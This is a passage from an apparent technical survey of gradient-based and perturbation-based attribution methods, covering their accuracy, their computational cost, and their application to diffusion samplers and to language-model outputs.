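Very small steps fail in bfloat16, which has no number between 1 and 1.0078. Suppose the output is 1 and the true slope is 1. A step of 0.001 should raise the output to 1.001, but this rounds back to 1, so the estimated slope is 0. A step of 0.005 gives 1.0078 after rounding, so the estimate is 1.56. Larger outputs make the problem worse because a logit near 20 can only change in increments of 0.125. A real network also rounds at every layer, so ε is usually larger than in the table. A backward pass in bfloat16 has rounding errors too, but it does not divide them by a small step.

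A central difference equals the average slope between x − h and x + h, which can differ from the slope at x when the step is large. The ripple 0.1·sin(20·x1) from the previous section has a slope of 2 at zero, but the step of 0.23 from the table gives an estimate of −0.43, which has the wrong sign. The ripple needs a smaller step because its third derivative is far larger than 1, but a user who sees only outputs rarely knows L or M in advance.

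### T-Explainer

Ortigossa, Dias and colleagues (2024), in *T-Explainer*, used central differences to build an attribution method for tabular data. The method uses binary search to look for the step size that gives the linear approximation closest to the model's outputs. The smallest step it considers is the smallest distance between any two rows of the dataset, so it needs data as well as access to the model. The method uses no random sampling, and repeated runs on the same input give identical scores.

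Ortigossa and colleagues tested T-Explainer on datasets with 4 to 28 features. On a synthetic dataset with 20 features, repeated runs of two other methods described below deviated from their own averages by up to 0.2 for SHAP and 0.03 for LIME. To test faithfulness, they kept only the features with the highest scores, set the rest to zero and measured how close the prediction stayed to the original (1 is best). With three of four features kept in a banknote dataset, T-Explainer scored 0.96 and the next best method 0.66. With one of 28 features kept in a dataset of particle collisions, LIME led 0.72 to 0.63. The mixed results are unsurprising because T-Explainer ranks features by slope, which reflects the effect of small changes, and setting a feature to zero is usually a large change.

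Ortigossa and colleagues also describe the method as additive, meaning that its scores should approximately reconstruct the prediction, which slopes generally do not do. The reconstruction came within 0.1 of the prediction for 56% of inputs with four features and 49% of those with 20. The other methods did worse on this test.

Categories such as "owns a home" are also difficult, because there are no values between yes and no. T-Explainer spreads the zeros and ones into small ranges and retrains a copy of the model on the altered data. The scores then describe the copy, which may not behave exactly like the original. Decision trees are a problem too, because a central difference on a tree is zero unless the step crosses a threshold. Ortigossa and colleagues say that the current version of T-Explainer does not fully support such models.

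### Random directions

Forward differences need one extra forward pass per feature, or 150,528 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Another approach moves all the features at once, in random directions. It estimates the gradient of f_σ, the blurred model from the previous section. If u is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then

∇f_σ(x) = E[f(x + σu) · u] / σ

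The formula follows from writing f_σ(x) as a weighted average of f(y) over all possible inputs y, with Gaussian weights centered at x. Changing x shifts the weights but not the values f(y), so only the weights need to be differentiated. The derivative of the weight at y with respect to x is the weight times (y − x)/σ², which equals u/σ when y = x + σu. The gradient of f_σ is therefore the average of f(y) · u/σ. This derivation never differentiates f, so the formula also works for functions with jumps.

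For the capped sum min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), with noise of 0.5 per feature, the estimate for each feature converges to 0.08, the same score SmoothGrad gives. The function still outputs 1 for most noisy copies of the input. The few copies with outputs below 1 tend to have both features shifted down, so lower features go with lower outputs and the scores are positive.

Used directly, the formula is very noisy. For a model that always outputs 1, the true gradient is zero, but with σ = 0.01 every sample contributes 100·u. Even the average of 10,000 samples typically misses zero by about 1 in each coordinate. The usual remedy is to subtract the output at x:

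g = (1/N) · Σₖ (f(x + σuₖ) − f(x)) / σ · uₖ

The subtraction leaves the expected value unchanged, because u averages to zero, and it makes the estimate for the constant model exactly zero. Another option is to compare f(x + σu) with f(x − σu), as in a central difference.

The variance is still large when there are many features, because the random directions overlap and each feature's estimate picks up noise from all the others. For a linear function of n features, Berahas and colleagues show that the expected squared error with N samples is (n + 1)/N times the squared length of the gradient. Reducing the typical error to half the gradient's length therefore takes about 4n samples, or 600,000 for the photograph, and reducing it to a tenth takes about 15 million. Forward differences would recover the same linear function, apart from rounding, with 150,529 forward passes.

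In a simulation with 32 features and 128 samples, Berahas and colleagues got an error below half the gradient's length only about half the time. They conclude that random directions have no advantage over finite differences for the standard optimization methods they studied. Attribution differs somewhat because the user may want the gradient of the blurred model, which finite differences at the original input do not estimate.

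### Path attribution from queries alone

GEEX, which Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-Like Explanation under a Black-Box Setting*, introduced, uses random directions to approximate Integrated Gradients. Each query takes a random point on the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, adds noise and runs the model once. The score of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/N) · Σₖ f(x′ + αₖ(x − x′) + σuₖ) · uₖᵢ / σ

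where αₖ is the random position along the line. One could instead estimate the gradient carefully at a few points on the path, but spreading single queries along the whole path lets neighbouring points share information. GEEX also pairs each noise vector with its negative to reduce the variance.

Cai and Wunder argue that, with enough queries, the GEEX scores satisfy completeness, but the identity for the blurred model implies a slightly different total, the change in the blurred output. For example, the capped sum rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (0.5, 0.5), but with noise of 0.5 the scores add up to 0.74.

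Cai and Wunder's experiments used 5,000 queries per image. Two small networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and a large one, Inception V3, classified ImageNet photographs. Cai and Wunder replaced pixels with baseline values, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and recorded the average fractional drop in confidence, where a larger drop is better. The next subsection covers RISE, a random-masking method.

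| | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEEX | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.795 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.881 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.884 | 0.840 | 0.378 |
| RISE | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.766 |
| LIME | 0.865 | 0.817 | 0.693 |
| random order | 0.309 | 0.357 | 0.400 |

GEEX slightly outperformed Integrated Gradients on the small images, which Cai and Wunder attribute to its denser coverage of the path. The blur could also have helped, and the comparison does not separate the two effects. GEEX did worse than Integrated Gradients on photographs, though the gap narrowed with more queries. Inception V3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so even one score per pixel means 89,401 scores. For a linear function with that many inputs, estimating the gradient from 5,000 independent random directions would leave an error vector about four times as long as the gradient itself.

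Cai and Wunder reduced the variance by blurring the noise they added to the photographs, so that neighbouring pixels changed together. This violates the formula's assumption that the noise in each pixel is independent, so each score mixes a pixel's slope with those of its neighbours. Cai and Wunder acknowledge that they give up some correctness to make the scores more useful.

The choice of test also affects the ranking. Replacing pixels with random noise instead of baseline values raised SmoothGrad's result on photographs from 0.378 to 0.856, compared with 0.743 for a random order. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues note in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that the drops measured in such tests may partly reflect how unfamiliar the altered images are to the model.

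### Occlusion and random masks

Occlusion replaces one feature, or a patch of features, with a baseline value and records how far the target score falls:

score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline)

This is a finite difference with a very large step that has not been divided by the step size.

On the capped sum at (1, 1), occlusion gives each feature a score of 0, because f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) are both 1. The plain gradient also gave 0, because it covers only a tiny step. Occlusion removes a whole feature, but the remaining one keeps the output at 1. Removing both would lower the output by 1, so occluding features one at a time can miss their joint effect.

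Scores from removing one feature at a time can also count an effect twice. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 1), removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1 and the scores add up to 2. Each score correctly measures the effect of removing one feature while keeping the other, but the scores do not divide the output between the features.

RISE hides many parts of an image at once. It generates small random masks, enlarges them to image size with soft edges, and runs the model on each masked copy. A pixel's score is the average output over the masks, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each. Cai and Wunder write that the enlarged masks let RISE handle shapes of any kind, whereas methods that first cut the image into fixed patches can separate an edge from its object.

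If the four possible on-off masks for two features are equally likely, the capped sum averages 1 when x1 is visible and 0.5 when it is hidden. RISE scores each feature by the average output when that feature is visible, so both features score 1. A third feature that the model ignored would score 0.75, the average over all masks. A high RISE score therefore means little unless it is compared with the scores of other pixels.

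### Local linear fits

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, also switches features on and off at random, but it fits a linear model to the results. For photographs the procedure is:

1. Group neighbouring pixels of similar colour into patches.
2. Make many copies of the image with random patches switched off, and run the model on each.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
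4. Fit a weighted linear model that predicts the output from which patches are on, and use its coefficients as the scores.

The patches keep the number of unknowns manageable. A linear fit with a separate coefficient for each of 150,528 inputs would need at least 150,529 samples, and far more to average out noise.

The weights in step 3 can strongly affect LIME's coefficients. If all four on-off combinations of the capped sum have equal weight, the coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5. If the original input instead has a weight of 1, the two copies with one feature missing have 0.5 each, and the copy with both missing has 0.1, both coefficients fall to 0.2. They approach zero as the last weight does, because the output changes only in that copy. LIME can therefore give each feature a coefficient anywhere between 0, which is occlusion's result, and half the output, depending on weights that a saliency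 map does not show.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Shapley attribution adds features to the baseline one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its changes over all possible orders of adding the features.

In the capped sum, the first feature added accounts for the whole output of 1, so each feature averages 0.5 over the two orders. Occlusion measures only the change from adding a feature last, which is 0 here for both features. The changes in every order add up to f(x) − f(x′), so Shapley values satisfy completeness.

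Integrated Gradients gives the same 0.5 on this function, but the two rules can differ, as they did for min(x1, x2) in the first section.

With d features there are 2^d combinations to evaluate, about a million for 20 features and a billion for 30. SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley methods for machine learning, therefore usually approximates the Shapley values. One approach samples random orders of the features. Each order takes about d forward passes and gives one contribution per feature, so 100 orders of 20 features take roughly 2,000 passes. KernelSHAP instead fits a linear model, as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values. On the capped sum, those weights force the fit to match the model exactly when both features are present and when both are absent, which gives each feature 0.5.

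Methods that remove features must also specify what replaces them. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three options: a fixed baseline value, values drawn from the data regardless of the features that are present, and values drawn from the data given those features. Suppose a model outputs x1 and ignores x2, but the two are always equal in the data, with 0 and 1 equally common. At (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the attributions must sum to 0.5. If absent values are drawn regardless of the other feature, x1 receives all of it. Drawing them given the other feature assigns 0.25 to each, because x2 determines x1 in the data.

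Researchers disagree about which version is better. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend ignoring the other features in almost all cases, because the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because ignoring the other features means evaluating the model on combinations that never occur. The example suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a feature the model never uses should get no credit when the goal is to learn what the model computes, though such credit may be acceptable when the goal is to learn which measurements are informative.

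Neither version explains why a prediction is wrong. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) gives the example of a building whose energy use differs sharply from a model's forecast. LIME describes how the forecast changes near the current inputs, and Shapley values describe how it differs from a reference distribution. Applying either method to the error, the forecast minus the measured energy use, gives the same attributions, because subtracting a constant changes neither slopes nor differences.

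### Where the two families agree

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proved that SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a modified form of LIME, have the same expected scores. C-LIME adds Gaussian noise to continuous features instead of switching patches on and off. It fits an ordinary linear model, weights all samples equally and does not push small coefficients to zero.

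The proof takes two steps. Let a be a noisy copy of the input, with independent noise of standard deviation σ in each feature. In a linear fit to unlimited samples, the coefficient of feature i is the covariance of aᵢ and the output, divided by the variance of aᵢ:

cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ²

Stein's lemma states that, for Gaussian noise, this covariance equals σ² times the average slope. The coefficient is therefore E[∂f/∂aᵢ], which SmoothGrad also estimates. It also equals the random-direction formula above, so all three methods estimate the gradient of the blurred model.

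The theorem holds only if both methods use the same Gaussian distribution, centred on the input. The noise may be correlated across features, but its covariance matrix must be invertible. The model must have no jumps, and it must have partial derivatives almost everywhere, with finite average size. The condition on jumps matters for a function that outputs 0 below zero and 1 above it. Its slope is 0 everywhere except at the jump, so SmoothGrad gives 0. At an input of zero, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, C-LIME gives 0.80 because the output is higher when the noise is positive. The two methods therefore disagree on decision trees and other models with thresholds, however many samples they use, and only C-LIME gives the gradient of the blurred model.

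The two methods can also need different numbers of samples, even though their expected scores are equal. Agarwal and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad needs no more than a number of samples that grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while their bound for C-LIME grows slightly faster than the number of features itself. Each backward pass in SmoothGrad returns a derivative for every feature, whereas each forward pass in C-LIME returns a single number. In experiments with small networks and 2 to 15 features, the two sets of scores were already close after about 100 samples. This is encouraging for tabular data but weak evidence about photographs with 150,000 inputs.

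The agreement also does not extend to LIME's usual on-off form. On the capped sum at (1, 1), C-LIME with noise of 0.5 gives each feature 0.08, as SmoothGrad does, whereas on-off LIME with equal weights gives 0.5. Both forms of LIME are perturbation methods, but only C-LIME matches the gradient method here. So whether a method uses gradients mainly determines what access and how many samples it needs, while the meaning of its scores depends more on how far it moves the features and what it puts in their place.

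## What does each method cost to run?

An attribution's running time depends mostly on how many times the model has to run, so researchers usually measure it in forward and backward passes. Gradient methods need far less computation than perturbation methods when there is one target score and many input features. Perturbation methods can need less when there are many target scores. A backward pass also takes much more memory than a forward pass.

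### Why one backward pass is enough

Suppose a network multiplies 1,000 inputs by a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix A, multiplies the result by a second such matrix B, and then takes a weighted sum with a row of 1,000 weights w. The gradient of the output is w·B·A, and its 1,000 derivatives are the same whichever product is computed first. Computing w·B first takes a million multiplications, and multiplying the resulting row by A takes another million. Computing B·A first takes a billion multiplications because it produces a full matrix rather than a row.

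A backward pass works from the left, the output side. Because there is only one output, it carries one derivative per unit of the current layer, so each layer takes about as much computation as it did in the forward pass. Training takes more because it also needs the derivatives for the weights. In differentiable programming, the general result is called the "cheap gradient principle". According to *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024), computing a gradient takes at most a constant multiple of the computation needed for the function itself, however many inputs there are.

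Finite differences cannot share work between inputs in this way, so the same 1,000 inputs take 1,001 forward passes, or 2,000 with central differences.

### Few inputs, many outputs

Forward-mode differentiation applies the chain rule from the input side. It computes each intermediate value together with its rate of change as the input moves in one chosen direction. In the miniature generator from the first section, pixel 1 = z1 · z2 and pixel 2 = z1² − z2. To find the effect of z1 at z = (2, 1), we set the rate of z1 to 1 and the rate of z2 to 0. The product rule then gives pixel 1 a rate of 1·1 + 2·0 = 1, and pixel 2 gets 2·2·1 − 0 = 4. This single pass, called a Jacobian-vector product, gives the whole z1 column of the Jacobian, whereas a backward pass gives one row.

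A full Jacobian therefore takes one forward-mode pass per input or one backward pass per output, as *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (2014) explains. For a generator with 512 latent coordinates and 786,432 output values, that means 512 forward-mode passes or 786,432 backward passes. Seeing how just three latent directions change the image takes three Jacobian-vector products. Finite differences can estimate the same changes with four ordinary forward passes and no special software, but with the truncation and rounding errors described in the previous section. If the user reduces the image to a single score, one backward pass again takes the least computation.

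Perturbation can also take fewer passes than gradients when a language model writes a long answer. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) counts the passes for a model that looks at an image with 50 regions and writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning. Hiding one region at a time takes 50 forward passes, plus one for the unaltered image. Each pass over the finished text scores all 2,000 tokens at once, so the 51 passes show how every region affects every token. The gradient method needs one backward pass because it combines the 2,000 tokens into a single target score. Making a separate map for each token would take 2,000 backward passes.

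### Counting passes

The table below gives the number of passes for a single target score. The example is a 2,000-token prompt for a model that represents each token as 4,096 numbers, as Llama-3.1-8B does. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients use 50 points each, and the Shapley estimate uses 100 random orders. The times are for passes that take 0.1 seconds each and run one after another.

| Method | Passes in general | Passes for the prompt | Time |
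|---|---|---|---|
| plain gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 + 1 | 0.2 seconds |
| SmoothGrad, n samples | n forward, n backward | 50 + 50 | 10 seconds |
| Integrated Gradients, n steps | n forward, n backward | 50 + 50 | 10 seconds |
| occlusion of d features | d + 1 forward | 2,001 | 3 minutes |
| Shapley values, m orders of d features | m(d − 1) + 2 forward | 199,902 | 5.6 hours |
| forward differences, k numbers | k + 1 forward | 8,192,001 | 9.5 days |
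| central differences, k numbers | 2k forward | 16,384,000 | 19 days |

The Shapley count is slightly below m times d because all the orders share their first input, the baseline, and their last, the full prompt. Finite differences take so long because they change each of the 8,192,000 numbers separately, while occlusion replaces a whole token at once. The plain gradient also includes a derivative for each of those numbers, and software then combines the 4,096 derivatives for each token into one score.

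Grouping tokens makes perturbation much faster. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes software that lets users treat a word, phrase or sentence as one feature. This is mainly to keep the perturbed text realistic, since replacing only "Palm" in "Palm Coast" produces a city that doesn't exist. If the 2,000 tokens form 100 sentences, occlusion drops to 101 passes, or 10 seconds, which is as fast as Integrated Gradients, and the Shapley estimate drops to 9,902 passes, or about 17 minutes. However, the scores no longer distinguish between words in a sentence.

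The same arithmetic applies to scoring a model's internal components. Activation patching replaces one activation at a time, so it takes M forward passes to score M components. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) presents a method that scores all M with one backward pass.

### Measured times

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) timed attribution methods on film reviews, using one graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. The table shows the average seconds per review for two language models.

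| Method | How it scores a token | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| attention | reads the weight that the last layer gives it | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Grad-ELLM | combines attention with gradients at the attention layers | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| saliency | takes the plain gradient | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| DeepLIFT | compares activations with those on a reference input | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| Integrated Gradients | averages gradients at 16 points on a path | 6.45 | 9.05 |
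| ReAGent | replaces words with suggestions from a second language model | 17.50 | 18.70 |
| Value Zeroing | sets its internal representation to zero and measures the effect | 45.20 | 47.80 |

On Llama, Value Zeroing took 72 times as long as saliency. Integrated Gradients used 16 points but took only about 10 times as long as saliency, probably because the software processed eight points at once. Batching saves time when the hardware has spare capacity, but it doesn't reduce the total computation. Huang and Chan limited ReAGent's replacement rounds to keep the experiment feasible, so its time is for a reduced search.

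A method's running time can vary even when its number of passes is fixed. *Tokengeist* (2026) compares ways of tracing which earlier parts of a conversation led to an AI agent's action. One of them, ContextCite, always uses 64 forward passes with parts of the context removed. On a model with 7 billion parameters, it took 9.5 seconds per action in one set of conversations and 25.5 in another, compared with about 0.2 seconds for reading attention weights. Tracing each source back to its own sources raised ContextCite's times to 23.3 and 70 seconds.

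### What a backward pass has to remember

A forward pass can discard a layer's values once the later layers have used them, but a backward pass needs many of those values to compute slopes. For example, the slope of z1 · z2 with respect to z1 is z2, so the software must keep z2 until it computes that slope. Because the backward pass reaches the earliest layers last, the software must store values from the whole network. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* notes that this storage can grow in proportion to the number of operations in the function. Forward-mode differentiation and perturbation methods do not need this storage.

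Gradient checkpointing saves memory by computing some values twice, without changing the gradient. In a network of 100 equal layers, the software can store the output of every tenth layer and discard the rest. During the backward pass, it reruns ten layers at a time from the nearest stored output. It then holds about 20 sets of values instead of 100, but has to do roughly one extra forward pass. *Approximate Adjoint Models for Memory and Compute-Efficient Online Learning of Hybrid Models* (2026) credits this square-root strategy to Chen and colleagues.

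### Backpropagation through a diffusion sampler

A diffusion sampler runs the same network dozens of times, and computing the derivative of the finished image with respect to the starting noise requires backpropagating through every run. With 50 steps, one gradient takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes through the network. Integrated Gradients with 50 points takes 2,500 of each. Many systems double these numbers by running the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without it.

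Memory usually runs out first, because plain backpropagation stores the activations from all the steps. Novack, McAuley and colleagues (2024) report that even two or three steps can exceed the available memory in *DITTO*, their method for steering a music generator. They solve this by checkpointing every step, which means storing only the noisy intermediate output between steps and rerunning the network one step at a time during the backward pass. This keeps memory use close to that of a single step but doubles the number of forward passes. The stored outputs are small compared with the activations. In the original Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works on compressed images, each output has 16,384 numbers, so 50 of them fill about 3 megabytes at 32-bit precision.

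Invertible samplers don't store the intermediate outputs at all, because they can recompute them from the final one. An ordinary step has the form

new x = a·x + b·N(x)

where N is the network. Undoing it requires N(x), but x is the unknown. *EDICT* (2022) gets around this by running two copies of the image, x and y, and updating them in turn:

new x = a·x + b·N(y)

Because y is still available, the software can recover the old x by computing N(y) again, subtracting b·N(y) and dividing by a. With a = 1, b = 0.1 and N(y) = y², the pair x = 2 and y = 3 gives a new x of 2.9, and subtracting 0.9 recovers the 2. The two copies tend to drift apart and distort the image, so EDICT also averages them slightly at each step, which it can also undo. *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023) used this sampler in its DOODL method to compute gradients for the starting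 noise. But running two copies doubles the network passes, and Novack and colleagues found checkpointing about twice as fast with half the memory.

The adjoint method treats the sampler as an approximate solution of a differential equation. It solves that equation backwards from the finished image, together with a second equation for how the gradient changes. *AdjointDPM* (2023) applies the method to diffusion models using constant memory. *Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) puts the computation at about three network passes per step, the same as checkpointing every step. The adjoint method can be less accurate, because an ordinary solver run backwards does not return exactly to its starting point. In *Rex* (2025), Blasingame and Liu constructed invertible versions of several common samplers, including random ones, that recover the starting point almost to machine precision. They report that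 earlier invertible samplers were numerically unstable.

*You Only Look One Step* (Dou, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the time and memory needed to compute one gradient with respect to the starting noise on an A100 graphics card. For a model that works on compressed images, the adjoint method took 17 seconds and 16 gigabytes, and DOODL took 27 seconds and 19 gigabytes. At 17 seconds per gradient, Integrated Gradients with 50 points would take about 14 minutes for one image.

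The researchers' own shortcut took 1.9 seconds and 10 gigabytes of memory. It runs the sampler as usual but differentiates only the first step, treating the network's later predictions as constants. It worked well for steering. In a search for small changes to the noise that would make a classifier mislabel the image, it succeeded in 96% of cases, compared with 53% for the adjoint method.

The shortcut is much less suitable for attribution, which should measure the actual sensitivity, than for steering, which only needs a direction that improves the result. If a sampler takes 50 steps and each subtracts one fiftieth of the current value, the starting value is multiplied by 0.98⁵⁰, so the true slope is 0.36. The shortcut gives 0.98 because it ignores the last 49 corrections. With many small steps, its slope stays near 1 unless the network's first prediction is very sensitive to the noise.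 The resulting map would mostly show the gradient with respect to the finished image, with little information about what the generator did with the noise.

The exact gradient can also be hard to use because it multiplies the Jacobians of all the steps. Over 50 steps, a small change that grows by 10% at each step ends up 117 times as large, while one that shrinks by 10% at each step ends up at 0.5% of its original size. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) lists such exploding and vanishing gradients among the problems of differentiating through a full sampler. For a few latent directions, it is simpler to rerun the sampler with slightly altered noise. This requires no stored activations and measures the effect of a change whose size the user chooses.

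### When gradients are unavailable

Users who can reach a model only through a company's interface must use perturbation methods. Huang and Chan list as a limitation that their method, Grad-ELLM, needs access to a model's internals, so it works only on open models such as Llama and Mistral.

Running a model through an interface takes time and costs money. Occluding the tokens of the 2,000-token prompt one at a time means sending about 4 million tokens. At an illustrative price of 2 dollars per million tokens, that explanation would cost 8 dollars, and the Shapley estimate would cost 800 dollars. Occluding 100 sentences instead would cost 40 cents.

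Access to a model's weights does not always make gradient methods usable. Choosing a token is a discrete step, so the chain rule does not apply across any point where a model writes text and then reads it back. The straight-through estimator passes the gradient on as if the discrete step were not there, but the result is no longer the derivative of what the model computes. The target score must also be differentiable. If it is a person's rating, or whether a generated program runs, the user has to change the input and measure the score again.

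## Which parts of a prompt shaped a language model's answer?

A language model that translates "The dog is black" into French writes "Le chien est noir" one token at a time. When it reaches "noir", its input includes both the English sentence and the "Le chien est" it has already written, so an attribution for "noir" can credit either. The French words make it likely that an adjective comes next, while "black" determines which adjective.

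### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen argues that an attribution score for generated text has no fixed meaning until the analyst has made five choices, which together form an Attribution Contract. Their initials spell SCOPE:

- score: the number to explain, such as a logit or a log-probability
- conditioning: what stays fixed while the method varies the rest
- output: the token, sentence or whole answer to explain
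- process: how the model generates text, for example from left to right
- eligible features: the parts of the input that can receive credit

The translation allows at least three contracts.

| Question | Score | What stays fixed | What can receive credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What made "noir" likely as the next word? | log-probability of "noir" | nothing | the prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Which prompt words made "noir" likely, given the French words before it? | log-probability of "noir" | "Le chien est" | the prompt |
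| Which prompt words account for the whole answer? | sum of the log-probabilities of all four words | "Le chien est noir" | the prompt |

In Nguyen's illustration, Integrated Gradients gives most of the credit to "Le chien est" under the first contract and to "black" under the second. Fixed words stay in the input with their real values. Under the third contract, the method varies the prompt and measures how likely the model is to write the same four words. Letting the model write a new answer each time would measure something different.

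Confusing the first two contracts can lead a user to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a model summarizes a document and invents a fact. A next-token map for the invented word may credit mostly the preceding words of the summary. A user who concludes that the document played no part commits what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. To find a passage that misled the model, the user has to keep the summary's earlier words fixed and score only the document. The two maps also suggest different repairs, the first to the way the model picks its words and the second to a passage in the document.

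Nguyen measured how much these choices matter by applying Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero vectors, to OLMoE-1B-7B's answers to 120 questions from a public dataset. Each answer had at most 16 tokens. Under the next-token contract, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total absolute score and the question only 25%. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions before the question, received 10%. The other 36% went to the chat template's formatting tokens, much of it to the marker that opens the sequence. Transformer language models often concentrate attention on this first token, although it has no content. These percentages could well be different for longer answers.

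Keeping the model's earlier tokens fixed also reordered the prompt. The rank correlation between the two orderings of the prompt tokens was 0.63, and nearly half of the top five changed. It is therefore not enough to compute a next-token map and then hide the model's own words. A small function shows why:

f(a, b, c) = a · c + 0.8 · b

Suppose a model's score is ac + 0.8b, where a and b are prompt features and c is an earlier output. All three equal 1, with a baseline of 0. If they rise together from the baseline, a and c each get an attribution of 0.5 and b gets 0.8, so b ranks highest among the prompt features. If c is held at 1 while a and b rise, a gets 1 and ranks above b.

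Changing only the score had a similar effect. The rank correlation was 0.57 between the logit and the log-probability, 0.62 between the logit and the probability, and 0.47 between the log-probability and the probability. The logit and log-probability rankings differ because a log-probability also depends on the competing words. If colours already have nearly all the probability, a prompt word that raises every colour's logit by the same amount will raise the logit of "noir" but hardly change its log-probability.

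The disagreement between probability and log-probability is more surprising, since one always rises with the other. At any single input, the gradient of the probability equals the gradient of the log-probability times the probability, so the two rank the tokens identically. But Integrated Gradients averages gradients over a path, and the probability changes along it, so points where "noir" is likely count for more when the score is the probability.

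### When the model switches experts

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The router can suddenly switch to other experts along the path of Integrated Gradients, and this switch breaks completeness.

Suppose one expert outputs x, another outputs x + 1, and the router switches from the first to the second when x passes 0.5. Between the baseline 0 and the input 1, the output rises by 2. The slope is 1 everywhere except at the switch, so Integrated Gradients gives x a score of 1 and misses the jump, however many points it uses. If the router's choice is frozen on the second expert, the output rises from 1 to 2 and the score of 1 accounts for the whole rise. Freezing restores completeness here, but for a model that never switches, so the explanation omits the effect of the switch.

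Nguyen compared the two procedures on 60 of the questions. When the router chose anew at every point, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the true difference was 56% with 20 points, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When the model kept the experts from the real input, the median gap fell from 37% with 50 points to 17% with 200. With 200 points, keeping the experts gave a smaller gap than choosing anew for 57 of the 60 questions. Even 17% is well above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues usually reached with older networks. Rounding may explain part of the remaining gap, because the model ran in bfloat16.

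Incomplete scores can still rank tokens usefully. For 91% of the output tokens, removing tokens in order of their attribution scores lowered the target score faster than removing them in random order. Completeness failures also depend on how the model generates text. Steerling-8B, a masked-diffusion model, starts with fully masked text and fills it in over several rounds. The attribution replays the order in which the model filled in the tokens, so no switch occurs along the path. Steerling-8B's completeness gap generally shrank as Nguyen added points, and reached 13% with 2,048.

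### Gradients for whole tokens

Two common methods combine the derivatives for a token's embedding, the vector that represents the token, into one score. The first takes the length of the gradient vector, which measures how much a small change to the embedding could change the target score. The second, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the matching number in the embedding and adds the products. If the gradient is (3, −4) and the embedding is (4, 3), the length is 5, but the products add up to 12 − 12 = 0. The target score is sensitive to this token, but shrinking its embedding slightly toward zero would leave the score almost unchanged.

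Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, use the length and vary what it explains. Just before a language model computes its logits, it has condensed the text into one vector y, the final hidden state. Each word in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, and its logit is the product of that vector with y. The influence of token t is

‖vᵀ Jₜ‖

where Jₜ is the Jacobian of y with respect to the token's embedding and v is a direction chosen by the user. One backward pass gives the influence of every token. The three "scopes" differ only in v:

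- Semantic Scope uses the vector of a particular word, so it explains that word's logit. This is the length of the plain gradient.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small move of y changes the whole probability distribution most.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself. A longer y scales up all the logits and concentrates the probability on fewer words, so this scope explains the model's confidence.

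For Fisher Scope, Liu and colleagues use the curvature of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how much a distribution changes. The divergence is zero for the unaltered prompt and cannot be negative, so its gradient there is zero and therefore not useful. The curvature follows from the model's probabilities and the word vectors. If only two words are possible, the resulting direction is the difference between their vectors, and Fisher Scope measures how strongly each token can shift probability between them.

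In a translation of Dante, Fisher Scope traced "world" to the Italian "mondo". For a phrase with no literal English equivalent, the model's probability was spread over several possible next words, and Fisher Scope traced the prediction to several Italian words. Explaining only one arbitrarily chosen candidate would have missed this broader influence. When a model continued a series of numbers from the Lorenz system, Temperature Scope highlighted earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one.

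Liu and colleagues tested the scopes on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and two datasets. They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. The best scope beat the better of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input in 10 of 12 comparisons, but often by a small margin. On one Llama model, for instance, Fisher Scope scored 1.32, gradient times input 1.28 and a random order 0.26. Fisher and Temperature Scope did well even though neither uses the correct word, whose log-probability the test measures.

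AttnLRP changes the backward pass instead of the target. It extends the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), described earlier, to transformers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions for transformers applied these rules only inside the attention blocks. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for the other operations as well:

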